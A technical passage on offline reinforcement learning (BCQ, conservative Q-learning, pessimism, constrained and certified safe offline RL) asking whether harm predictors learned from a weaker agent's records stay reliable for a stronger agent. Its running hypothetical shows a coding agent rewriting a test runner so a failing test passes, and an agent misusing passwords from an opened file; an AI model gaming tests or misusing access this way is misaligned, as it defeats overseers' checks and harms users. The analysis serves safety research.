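Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari video games and found that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but is not its main cause. Their agents already used a form of double Q-learning, yet the passive agent generally failed to learn properly from the active agent's data. On average, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states.

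The team then ran further tests on a smaller set of games. In one, the passive agent trained on targets computed entirely from the active agent's estimates. Its overestimation disappeared, but its performance improved only a little. In another, the researchers copied a well-trained agent exactly and trained the copy to predict the total rewards that the original went on to collect. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the target. The copy's predictions became accurate on the recorded behaviour, but its performance collapsed when it acted on them, because it had misjudged actions that the original rarely took.

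This result matters for safety labels because a harm classifier is also trained with supervised learning. Low error on recorded behaviour did not make the predictions safe to act on, and more training on the same data made the passive agent worse. The gap narrowed substantially when 10–20% of the data came from the passive agent's own behaviour, and closed when half of it did.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

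Fujimoto and colleagues propose to fix this by stopping the learner from considering unfamiliar actions. In its simplest form, batch-constrained Q-learning changes only the maximum in the Bellman update, restricting it to actions that the records contain for the next state, so a missing action can no longer affect the target.

The method has been proven to work in deterministic settings, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one recorded example is enough to show what an action does. The records must also be "coherent", meaning that every next state in them also appears as a starting point, unless the episode ends there. Complete trajectories always satisfy this. Under these conditions and the usual assumptions about learning rates and sampling, the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least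 as well as the one that produced the data. If results are partly random, one example is not enough, and the guarantee no longer holds.

With continuous movements, an exact match with a recorded action is unlikely, so the practical version, BCQ, works with similar actions:

1. A generative model learns to produce the kinds of actions that the records contain for a given state.
2. The model proposes several candidate actions.
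3. A second network adjusts each candidate, within a small fixed range, to raise its Q-value.
4. The policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value.
5. During training, two Q-networks score the candidates for the next state, and the target gives more weight to the lower score. This penalises actions on which the networks disagree.

BCQ imitates the recorded policy when it has one candidate action and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. On expert data, allowing larger adjustments lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable, as one would expect if extrapolation were the problem.

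BCQ matched or beat the policy that supplied the data in all three earlier experiments and in a fourth, where that policy acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ also outperformed every other method tested, except on pure expert data, where plain imitation did best.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) reported less encouraging results. It adapted BCQ to problems with a fixed list of actions and tested it on nine Atari games, using 10 million steps of data from a single, partly trained agent with added noise. The adapted version allows an action only if its estimated probability under the recorded policy is more than a set fraction (0.3 in these tests) of the most likely action's probability. BCQ beat all the other offline methods in every game, but in most games it only matched the original agent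 without the noise. The paper describes this as closer to "robust imitation" than to real improvement.

The example of the weak coding agent with the failing test illustrates this rule's drawback. The agent's most likely action, editing the function, has a probability of 0.60, so the rule allows only actions with a probability above 0.18. Editing the function and running the test again are both allowed. The rule blocks rewriting the test runner, as it should, but it also blocks changing a configuration file, which the classifier had judged correctly. The strong agent currently chooses one of these two blocked actions 60% of the time. The filter also ignores harm, so a harmful action that the weak agent took often would remain available. BCQ therefore protects the learned values by limiting the strong policy to actions that the weak policy commonly takes, although developers presumably built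 the strong system to do more than that.

The restriction can hurt performance when coverage is good. *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) notes that BCQ can do worse than ordinary deep Q-learning on data from a random policy. If the dataset is large enough, few actions are missing from it, and the restriction mainly prevents improvement. Later researchers have tried to loosen the restriction. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that a limited, controlled amount of extrapolation can help.

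Deciding which unfamiliar actions to allow is still difficult. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sorts them into beneficial and detrimental ones and reports that the beneficial group has higher Q-values. This is weak evidence by itself, because those Q-values come from a learned network whose estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar actions. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares search methods and reports that the one that found actions with the highest Q-values also strayed furthest from the recorded data, and that its actions did not perform well.

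### What carries over to safety labels

A one-step harm classifier can be wrong about actions missing from its data, but its errors don't compound. It is trained on the experts' labels, so a wrong guess about one action never becomes the training target for another. If the records contain no rewrites of the test runner, the classifier may label a rewrite safe, but that error doesn't change its predictions for other commands.

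A predictor of long-run harm suffers from both problems if it learns by Bellman updates. Suppose editing the function leads to a total future harm of 2, and rewriting the test runner, which is missing from the records, leads to 10. The network predicts 0 for the rewrite. A policy that minimises predicted harm will choose the rewrite, so the predicted harm of reaching a failing test falls to 0, although the true figure under this policy is 10. Bellman updates then pass the false value to every command that leads to a failing test, including commands that the weak agent ran thousands of times and that experts labelled correctly.

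Developers can avoid this compounding by training the predictor on the total harm in each complete recorded episode. But those totals still reflect how the weak agent, not the strong one, behaved after the action. The Atari results also show that a policy can fail badly when it acts on such predictions.

Selection can affect even a one-step classifier, depending on how developers use it. If developers train the strong policy to get low harm scores, or have it draft ten responses and keep the one with the lowest score, they favour responses whose harm the classifier underestimates. The more responses the policy can produce, the more likely it is that one of them is harmful and has a low score. A classifier that only monitors a finished policy does not have this effect, because it does not influence which actions the policy takes.

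## What does conservative Q-learning guarantee, and what does it cost?

BCQ protects learned values by ruling out actions that the weak policy rarely takes. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but lowers the learned values of actions that a new policy favours more than the weak policy did. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and proved that, under certain conditions, its predictions do not overstate how well the new policy will perform. To get this guarantee, CQL lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without learning anything about them, so it may undervalue good ones.

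### The objective

CQL learns a Q-function by minimising this loss:

α × (average Q over the actions of μ − average Q over the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

All the averages use only recorded states. The distribution μ(a|s) determines which actions are penalised, and it is normally close to the policy being trained. Minimising the loss lowers Q for those actions and, because of the minus sign, raises it for the recorded actions, which come from the weak policy π_β(a|s). The squared term fits Q to the usual Bellman target. α sets the strength of the penalty, and at α = 0 the method is ordinary value learning.

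In the version Kumar and colleagues tested most, μ gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The penalty then falls mainly on the actions that currently look best, where overestimation does the most damage.

### The penalty for a single step

Suppose the episode ends after one action, so that the target is simply the reward r(a). (In this section r(a) is a reward, not a density ratio.) If the learner keeps a separate table entry for each action, it can minimise the loss one entry at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

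α(μ(a) − π_β(a)) + π_β(a)(Q(a) − r(a)) = 0

and dividing by π_β(a) gives

Q(a) = r(a) − α(μ(a)/π_β(a) − 1)

The penalty on an action is therefore α × (density ratio − 1). The table applies this formula to the weak and strong coding agents at the failing test, with α = 0.1 and the strong agent's probabilities as μ. The last column omits the part of the loss that raises recorded values.

| Action | Density ratio | Change in value | Change without the raising term |
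|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the function | 0.33 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Run the test again | 0.67 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Change a configuration file | 2.2 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Rewrite the test runner | 40 | −3.90 | −4.00 |
| Average for the strong agent | | −1.56 | −1.66 |
| Average for the weak agent | | 0 | −0.10 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the test runner. The estimated value of editing the function, the weak agent's most common action, rises slightly. The raising term adds exactly α to every action's value, so it doesn't change which action looks best, but it stops the learner from undervaluing the weak agent's behaviour.

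The penalty lowers the strong agent's average value by αχ², where χ² is the strong agent's chi-squared divergence from the weak agent. This is because the penalty on each action is α × (density ratio − 1), and the density ratio averages 1 + χ² over the strong agent's actions. With α = 0.1 and χ² = 15.6, the average value falls by 1.56.

### What the theorems promise

Over many steps the penalties add up. Let F[x] be the expected discounted sum of x over the current step and all later ones under the new policy π. Theorem 3.1 covers the loss without the raising term. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every recorded state s and every action a,

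Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) − α F[μ/π_β] + F[e]

where Q̂ is the learned value and Q the true one. The term e allows for sampling error. It equals c·R_max/((1 − γ)√n), where n is the number of records of that action in that state, R_max is the largest possible reward, and c depends on δ and on how variable the results are. If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh e, the learned value of every action is below its true value.

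Theorem 3.2 restores the raising term and sets μ equal to π. It then bounds the policy's value, V̂(s), which is the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions:

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α F[χ²] + F[e]

Here χ² is the divergence of π from the weak policy in each state, as in the one-step case. With a divergence of 15.6 at every step, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the penalty is about 156. As the number of records grows, e shrinks, so a smaller α is enough to keep the prediction from being too high. With no sampling error, any α above zero is enough.

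The second theorem bounds only the average value. In the example, the learned value of editing the function is 0.07 too high, even though the strong agent's overall value is too low. Both theorems apply only to states in the records, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may reach other states once it is running. If the strong agent reaches a deployment stage that the weak agent never saw, neither bound covers what it does there.

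A third condition is needed because the policy keeps changing during training. Theorem 3.3 bases the penalty on the current Q-values, but allows the policy to lag behind them by a total variation distance of up to ε. The bound still holds if χ² is at least ε times the largest density ratio. If the strong agent's probabilities in the example were those implied by the Q-values, this would require 15.6 ≥ 40ε, so ε could be as large as 0.39. The team gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, about a third to a tenth of the Q-function's, so that the policy would change slowly. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

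Kumar and colleagues also compare the finished policy with the weak one. With high probability, the finished policy's true return is at least the weak policy's return plus the improvement measured on the records, minus a sampling-error term. This term grows with √(1 + χ²) and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. To keep it equally small, a policy as far from the weak policy as the strong agent's is would therefore need about 17 times as many records as one identical to the weak policy.

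### As the weak policy's probability approaches zero

The one-step solution divides by π_β(a), so it fails if the weak policy never takes the action. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the records' support contains every action that μ penalises. The penalty still grows very quickly as π_β(a) approaches zero. If the weak agent rewrote the test runner once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100, the penalty would rise from 3.9 to 39.9. If it did so once in a million times, the penalty would be about 40,000.

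If an action never appears in the records, no record pulls its value, Q(a), towards a reward. The loss keeps falling as Q(a) falls, so it has no minimum. Kumar and colleagues note that one can limit Q-values to a fixed range, in which case the unseen action gets the lowest value allowed. That value then depends only on the range the developer picked, not on the records.

If μ is computed from the Q-values, the penalty grows much more slowly, because an action's share of μ shrinks as its value falls. With equal rewards for all four actions and α still at 0.1, the test runner's value would fall by about 1.0 instead of 3.9. If the weak agent's probability of using it were one in a million, the value would fall by about 8.3. The value still has no lower limit if the weak agent never uses it.

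Real datasets only give estimates of action probabilities, based on counts, so the penalty on a rare action depends partly on chance. If 100 records of the failing test include one rewrite, the estimated probability of a rewrite is 0.01 and the penalty is 3.9. With two rewrites the penalty is 1.9, and with none the rewrite's value has no lower limit.

### Results on robots and games

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that includes simulated walking robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random movement and 100 to an expert. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "mixed" data from several policies. The table gives CQL's score, averaged over four training runs, with the best score among the five other methods in brackets.

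| Data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.4 (30.5) | 10.8 (12.0) | 7.0 (6.7) |
| Medium | 44.4 (45.5) | 58.0 (47.6) | 79.2 (81.3) |
| Mixed | 46.2 (45.9) | 48.6 (25.3) | 26.7 (11.3) |

CQL scored about the same as the best alternative on most of the single-policy datasets and much higher on two of the three mixed ones. The Walker2d comparison on mixed data needs some caution because the paper prints identical scores for all five rival methods on another Walker2d dataset, which looks like a copying error. There is clearer evidence that some safeguard against unfamiliar actions helps, since SAC, a standard method without one, scored below 1 on all three medium datasets. But conservatism could not make up for poor data, and the Hopper and Walker2d policies trained on random data did barely better than random movement.

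In five Atari games, CQL's advantage was greatest with the least data. With 1% of another agent's records, it scored 14,012 in Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two other methods, and 61 in Breakout, compared with 11. With 10% of the records, it still led in those games but came second in Seaquest and Asterix.

The team also compared each method's predicted value with the return its policy earned on three Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 on medium data, 11 on mixed data and 43 on combined medium and expert data. Without the raising term, they were too low by 157, 23 and 151. A common alternative is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest prediction. This overestimated returns by at least 2,470 even with 20 networks, and by 26 trillion on medium data with two. BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded one but doesn't penalise Q-values, overestimated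 by between 4 and 1,399. These results support the theorem's main claim for deep networks, which the proofs don't fully cover, but they come from only one simulated robot.

On expert Hopper data, BEAR's Q-function also valued the best of a set of random actions above the recorded expert actions. The gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. CQL generally valued the recorded actions above the best random one. Keeping a policy near the data is therefore not always enough if its Q-function still overvalues actions outside the data.

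### When poor data crowd out good data

The penalty depends on how often the weak policy took an action, not on how well the action turned out. CQL can therefore penalise a good action heavily if the records contain mostly bad behaviour. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Shao and colleagues trained CQL on mixtures of random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each mixture had a million samples, 50% to 90% of them random. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose.

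Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive conservatism and a scarcity of good training samples. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, because the number of expert samples fell from 500,000 to 100,000 as the random share rose. A less conservative method might also have declined.

Their remedy trains more often on rare kinds of records and removes the penalty on a policy's value until χ² exceeds a chosen tolerance. They report better results than earlier methods on most tasks. For a single step, however, the tolerance raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so rewriting the test runner would still rank just as far below editing the function. Any benefit from the tolerance must come from comparisons between states or from how a neural network generalises.

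Random data can sometimes help. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested offline methods on scheduling problems, and several did best when they learned from random schedules. The paper's own method, CDQAC, had an error of 10.7% after training on random schedules and 13.1% after training on a narrow set of better ones. Random behaviour tries many different actions, so it can improve coverage as long as it does not displace scarce good examples.

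### How much coverage does pessimism need?

Offline learning would be nearly hopeless if the records had to cover every policy that a learner might consider. Theoretical work on pessimism, another name for conservatism, shows that one good policy is enough. The simplest version gives each action a score L(a) that is very likely to be below its true average reward R(a), and then picks the action with the highest score. Call that action â, and compare it with any other action b. Because R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(b),

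R(b) − R(â) ≤ R(b) − L(b)

Jiang and Xie (2025) use this argument in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* to explain the general result. The loss relative to b depends only on how far the learner underestimates b. Poor coverage of the other actions does not increase this loss, and b need not be the best action.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that picking the action with the highest average reward can fail even when most of the data covers the best action. For any dataset of at least 500 records, they construct a problem in which the best action makes up about 91% of the records, yet this method loses nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 because a rarely tried action looks excellent by chance. Their pessimistic rule subtracts a margin of √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)) from each average, where A is the number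 of actions, n is the number of records of the action, and δ is the allowed chance of error. With this rule, the loss shrinks as √(C*/N), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the size of the dataset and C* is the largest density ratio of the best policy alone.

With 1,000 records of the failing test in the expected proportions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.07 for editing the function and 0.50 for rewriting the test runner. With 100,000 records, the margin for rewriting the test runner falls to 0.05. CQL's penalty at a fixed α depends on the density ratio, not the number of records, so it lowers the estimated value of rewriting the test runner by 3.9 whether the records contain ten rewrites or a thousand.

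The result extends to long tasks. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a margin for uncertainty from the learned value at every step. If the margins are valid, the policy's loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's own path. Pessimism removes one main part of the possible loss, which comes from choosing actions whose learned values are too high by chance. They prove that no method can remove the other main part, which comes from uncertainty about the best policy itself. Rashidinejad and colleagues find a similar limit for tasks with several starting situations, where part of the loss comes from situations in which the best action never appears in the records.

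These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to train some good policy from a weak system's records, since pessimism will nearly match the best policy that the records cover well. They are much less useful to a developer who already has a strong policy and wants to know whether it is safe, because the records then have to cover that particular policy. For example, a guarantee about editing the function does not help to judge an agent that rewrites the test runner 40% of the time.

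The theory is also hard to apply to large neural networks. Jiang and Xie say that valid margins for individual actions are difficult to obtain beyond simple linear models, and that common substitutes break the guarantee. Developers often penalise a policy's KL divergence from the recorded policy instead, including when they train language models on human feedback. Jiang and Xie consider this a very weak restraint because the logarithm lets density ratios become enormous. If the weak agent's probability of rewriting the test runner fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, χ² would rise from 16 to about 1,600, but the KL divergence would rise only from 1.3 to 3.2 nats. A KL penalty therefore rules out fewer good actions than CQL does but protects much less against bad ones.

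### How conservatism can forbid a good action

Suppose the bug is in the test runner itself, so only rewriting the runner helps. That action earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The weak agent has occasionally rewritten the runner, and the recorded reward is correct every time.

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL in effect maximises a policy's return on the records minus α times its χ² penalty. With α = 0.1, the policy that maximises this quantity rewrites the test runner only 6% of the time and otherwise behaves much like the weak agent. Its average reward is 0.06 out of a possible 1, and more records of the same kind would not raise it. Rashidinejad and colleagues' rule would choose the rewrite every time after ten examples, because the rewrite's reward of 1 minus the margin of 0.50 is higher than every other score.

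Lowering α to 0.005 or less would make CQL choose the rewrite every time. But the test runner's penalty in the earlier table would then be only about 0.2, and the average of ten noisy rewards could easily be too high by that much. Choosing α well normally requires trying out the resulting policies, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

If the weak agent had never rewritten the test runner, no choice of α would help. CQL, like any other method, could not tell from the records whether the action was harmless or disastrous, and it would give the action a low value either way. (For predicted harm, the cautious error is an estimate that is too high.)

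### How CQL compares now

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce CQL's pessimism while keeping its protection. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) describes CQL's performance as highly sensitive to α and proposes CPQL, which learns from longer stretches of each recorded trajectory instead of one step at a time. In effect, CPQL estimates the value of a mixed policy that follows the weak policy with probability λ and the new one otherwise. With λ = 0.5 in the coding example, the single-step penalty on the mixed policy's value would be 0.78, half the penalty on the strong agent's value. Kim and Oh report that CPQL consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL and works over a wide range of α. It does so partly by staying closer to the weak policy, so it doesn't remove the need for data on what a very different policy would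 do.

CQL remains a competitive baseline, though not a clear winner. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares CQL at default settings with IQL, which avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions, and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to ordinary learning. CQL generally matched IQL and clearly beat it in two environments, but IQL was more reliable overall. TD3+BC generally did worse than both. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) uses learned values to steer an already trained policy. Steering with CQL's values improved on the original policy in only 4 of 12 tests, and steering with IQL's values did so in 5.

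*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) reports a less favourable result from training controllers for a warehouse system. CQL improved on the existing controller by 23% on a separately learned estimate of long-term value, compared with 10% for both BCQ and TD3+BC. But it reduced the time that the system spent throttled by only 3%, against 8% for BCQ. Its average immediate reward fell by 114%, ranging from a 17% gain to a 226% loss across five training runs, while BCQ's hardly changed. These figures don't prove that CQL's controller was worse, because a policy can give up immediate reward for later gains. But they show why a developer shouldn't choose a controller on its estimated value alone, even when the method that trained it is conservative.

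## Can an agent learn what is unsafe from a weaker agent's records?

CQL learns a single value, total reward, so a developer who cares about harm has to build it into the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate. The agent earns as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays under a limit l:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l

R(π) and C(π) are the policy's expected total reward and cost, usually with later steps discounted. A weaker agent's records can supply the costs, but the learner has to guess the cost of any action missing from them. A recorded cost may also be correct for the weak agent but wrong for the strong one.

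The limit applies only to the average cost across episodes, so a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 240 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 25. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint forbids any violation at any step.

### Cautious predictions of cost

A learner typically trains one Q-function for reward and another for cost. The dangerous errors are overestimating reward and underestimating cost, so cautious predictions of cost should err high. Xu and colleagues train two reward networks and use the lower prediction, but they don't do this for cost because it would tend to underestimate cost.

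Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, apply this idea to simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Their only safety label records whether a catastrophic failure has happened, so the cost Q-value is the probability that the episode will end in failure. The method has four parts:

1. Train the cost predictor with CQL's loss, but reverse the sign of the penalty. This raises the predicted cost of actions that the current policy favours more than the records do.
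2. Before each move, draw candidate actions from the policy and reject any whose predicted failure probability is above a threshold. If 100 candidates all fail, take the one with the lowest prediction.
3. Train the policy on reward minus a multiple of predicted cost, and adjust the multiple according to how far the cost is from the limit.
4. Keep each new policy close to the previous one in KL divergence.

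For the coding agents at the failing test, with α = 0.1 as before, the reversed penalty would add 3.9 to the predicted probability that rewriting the test runner leads to failure. The method caps predictions at 1, so it would treat the rewrite as certain to fail, whatever the true risk. The penalty would also subtract 0.07 from the prediction for editing the function, the weak agent's most common action. The predictions are cautious on average but not for every action, and an error of 0.07 matters when the limit on failures is 3%, as it was in some of the paper's experiments. The problem is smaller in the paper's own setting, where the records come from recent versions of the same policy and density ratios stay near 1.

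Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each update. The bound is the chosen limit plus a sampling error, minus a correction for overestimating the failure risk, plus a term for how much the policy has changed. With the paper's settings, the last term is about 1,400 times the largest effect the update could have on the failure probability in any one state. The paper can guarantee in advance only that this effect is at most 2, which allows the term to reach 2,800. The correction subtracts at most 200, so the bound can be far above 1, the highest possible probability. The bound shows why small updates and high risk estimates help, but it gives no usable figure unless the updates hardly change the risk.

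In five simulated tasks, a point and a car had to cross mazes with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or, in a separate task, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred when the limit was zero, mainly because the cost predictor was inaccurate early in training.

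In these experiments the agent kept collecting its own data, so it could correct its mistakes. In the only experiment that started from outside labels, the team gave the car 1,000 examples, marked unsafe if the car was inside a trap, and failures fell further. Labels of this kind transfer easily because whether the car is inside a trap doesn't depend on which policy is driving.

### Learning costs from a fixed set of records

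Xu and colleagues' method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), never collects new data. They explain that adding a cost limit to a method such as BCQ, which stays close to the recorded policy, isn't enough. If some of the records come from an unsafe policy, staying close means copying some unsafe behaviour. Deleting those records removes high-reward actions that a better policy could have combined with safe ones. The drawback of reversing CQL's sign is that it raises the cost of everything the new policy favours, including actions that the records cover well.

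CPQ instead raises the cost only of unfamiliar actions:

1. A generative model learns what recorded actions look like in each state and flags actions from the new policy that look different. Training pushes the predicted cost of flagged actions to about 1.5 times the limit. Other actions keep the usual Bellman target.
2. The reward update counts the value of the next action only if its predicted cost is within the limit. Otherwise it counts zero, which is a pessimistic value because the paper assumes that rewards are never negative.
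3. The policy maximises reward with the same filter in place.

If the strong coding agent proposed rewriting the test runner, and the model flagged it, CPQ would predict a cost above the limit. The reward expected after the rewrite would drop to zero, which would also lower the value of commands that lead to it. CPQ inflates the cost to rule the action out, so the high cost is not evidence that the action is harmful. Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable α raises the predicted costs of flagged actions above the limit, but they assume, as CQL's theorems do, that the recorded policy sometimes takes each of those actions.

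The tests of CPQ used three simulated walking robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where the cost was the torque applied to the joints. Each dataset had two million samples, half from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe one with high rewards. CPQ earned higher rewards than versions of BCQ and BEAR with cost limits, and stayed within its own limit. This is a fairly easy test of transfer from a weak source, because the unsafe policy had already demonstrated the high-reward behaviour and the torque cost of an action doesn't depend on what the robot does next.

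CPQ did much worse in a later, broader test. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested CPQ on 15 tasks from DSRL, the collection of robot and driving records described earlier. It kept the average cost within budget on only four tasks, and on three of those the reward collapsed. In Walker2d, for example, its reward was 33, compared with about 2,700 for plain imitation of all the data. In one driving task, its average cost was 460 against a budget of 25. Newer methods do better. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine learned reward and cost values with a model that generates actions in sequence, and report that it consistently beats strong baselines across 38 DSRL tasks.

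### When the same action has a different cost

Suppose both coding agents open a file of passwords. Opening it does no harm by itself. The weak agent goes on to misuse a password 1% of the time and the strong agent 30% of the time, and each misuse has a cost of 1. The expected cost of opening the file is then

- weak agent: 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- strong agent: 0 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

If experts call an action safe when its expected cost is below 0.05, they will correctly label opening the file as safe for the weak agent. The same label would be wrong for the strong agent, solely because of what it does after opening the file. A conservative penalty on opening the file would not help if both agents open it equally often, because the density ratio would be 1 and the action would not count as unfamiliar.

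Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from another policy's records, can sometimes correct this. One approach gives each recorded continuation a weight equal to its density ratio:

| After opening the file | Weak agent | Strong agent | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuses a password | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 1 |
| Does not | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0 |

In total, 10,000 recorded openings would include about 100 misuses. Counting each one 30 times gives 3,000, or an average cost of 0.30 per opening, which is correct for the strong agent. The standard error is about 0.03. With only 100 openings, the records could easily contain no misuses, and the estimate would then be zero.

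Reweighting works only if the records show what happened after the file was opened and the penalty is attached to the misuse. If the developers kept only the experts' verdict on the opening, they have nothing to reweight. They also need both agents' probabilities for the later actions. Most importantly, the weak agent must sometimes do what the strong agent would do, because reweighting can't add a kind of misuse that the records lack.

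Long sequences make the weights unmanageably large. Suppose the misuse takes three steps, and at each step the weak agent continues with probability 0.01 and the strong agent with probability 0.30. The weight for the whole sequence is then 27,000, and the weak agent completes it only once in a million opportunities. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) note a similar problem with an earlier method that caps the ratio between a new policy's probabilities and an old one's. That method's bound on the probability of a violation grows with the length of the episode until it no longer rules out any probability.

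The other approach is to learn the cost with Bellman updates that use the strong policy's choice of next action. If the predictor has learned that misuse costs 1, it can compute a cost of 0.30 for opening the file without multiplying any weights. But if the records don't include the misuse, the predictor has to extrapolate its cost, and any error carries over to the predicted cost of opening the file. Xu and colleagues tested a method that evaluates costs this way and assumes that the recorded policy explored widely. The method diverged in all three of their robot tasks, which they attribute to unfamiliar actions.

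### Certifying the records instead of the policy

Haroon and Fleming's method chooses which recorded trajectories are safe enough to imitate and certifies that choice statistically, rather than estimating a new policy's costs. First, a network learns to score states from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of 30-step clips, each labelled only with which clip was safer. The method ranks trajectories by the average score of their states. It then draws 200 trajectories at random and obtains a label for each that records whether its total cost went over budget. These labels determine how far down the ranking the selection can go. Finally, a policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories.

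The test starts with the top 15% of trajectories, which contain about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. If this group contains 28 labelled trajectories and a quarter of the group is unsafe, about seven of the 28 should be labelled unsafe. The test passes only if about three or fewer are. If it passes, the method tests larger selections until one fails. If the first selection fails, the method gives no certificate and uses a cautious selection, reported as uncertified.

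The method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. The certificates it issues can still be wrong more than 10% of the time. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of repeated draws of 200 labels produced a certificate, and every one of those certificates was wrong.

The method certified a selection on four of the 15 DSRL tasks. The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15. Imitating only trajectories known to be under budget also succeeded on 12, but requires a label for every trajectory in the dataset. All the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the results don't show how errors by human judges would affect the method.

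### Why 200 labels can be enough

In a separate experiment, Haroon and Fleming trained a classifier on the 200 over-budget labels, without the comparisons between clips. They gave every state its trajectory's label, which produced roughly 200,000 labelled states because each trajectory has about 1,000. Many of these labels are crude, since an unsafe trajectory contains many harmless states. Even so, policies trained on the classifier's selections were within budget on 11 of the 15 tasks.

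Using far fewer labelled states made little difference. When the classifier was trained on a hundredth of them, about 2,000, the unsafe share of its selections rose from 29% to 35%, and the policies were still within budget on ten tasks. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with exact costs made no clear difference either. Haroon and Fleming conclude that a few simple features of the state, such as speed, reveal most of what matters for safety in these tasks. In four of the five tasks with speed limits, the network trained on comparisons was most sensitive to the measurement that defines the cost.

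Haroon and Fleming's main scorer does not take actions as input, so it can score a trajectory from any policy. This helps transfer when harm is visible in the situation itself. For a coding agent, a deleted customer database looks much the same whichever agent deleted it, so a label on that state could carry over. A version of the scorer that also takes actions as input gives meaningful scores only for actions within the recorded policy's support.

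A state in which a password file is open, however, doesn't show what the agent will do next. The state scores also fall as a violation approaches, which suggests they partly reflect what the recorded policies tended to do next. The scores could therefore be too favourable for a strong agent that behaves worse from the same state.

### Does the guarantee cover new states?

The certificate describes a fixed set of records and doesn't limit the cost of a policy trained on them, even one trained only to imitate them. In the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well under the 25% target, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on trajectories known to be under budget exceeded the budget on 3 of 20 tasks.

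In Haroon and Fleming's formula, the policy's expected cost is at most the cost of the behaviour it imitates plus 2T²cε, where T is the episode length, c is the largest cost per step and ε is the average imitation error. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and an error of one in a thousand, the second term is 2,000, which is far too large for the bound to be useful with a budget of 20 or 25. The term grows with the square of the episode length for the same reason as the imitation bound in the first section.

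The results also depend on how strongly the learner pursues reward. Haroon and Fleming gave certified selections to the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which generates actions to match a requested reward and cost. With the 25% target, CDT stayed within budget in all 36 runs on the four tasks that had certificates. With a looser target of 40%, it stayed within budget on only 14 of 24 selections, compared with 22 for simple imitation. Imitation averages over the data, so a minority of unsafe trajectories has limited influence, while a reward-seeking learner favors those trajectories if they earned more. A more capable learner may therefore need records with fewer unsafe trajectories than a weaker one does.

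In some tasks, safe policies earned considerably less reward. In a navigation task called CarGoal1, CDT earned 26 when trained on the full data but went over budget. When trained on the certified selection, it was safe but earned only 7.5. As with BCQ, restricting the data greatly reduced what the stronger method could achieve.

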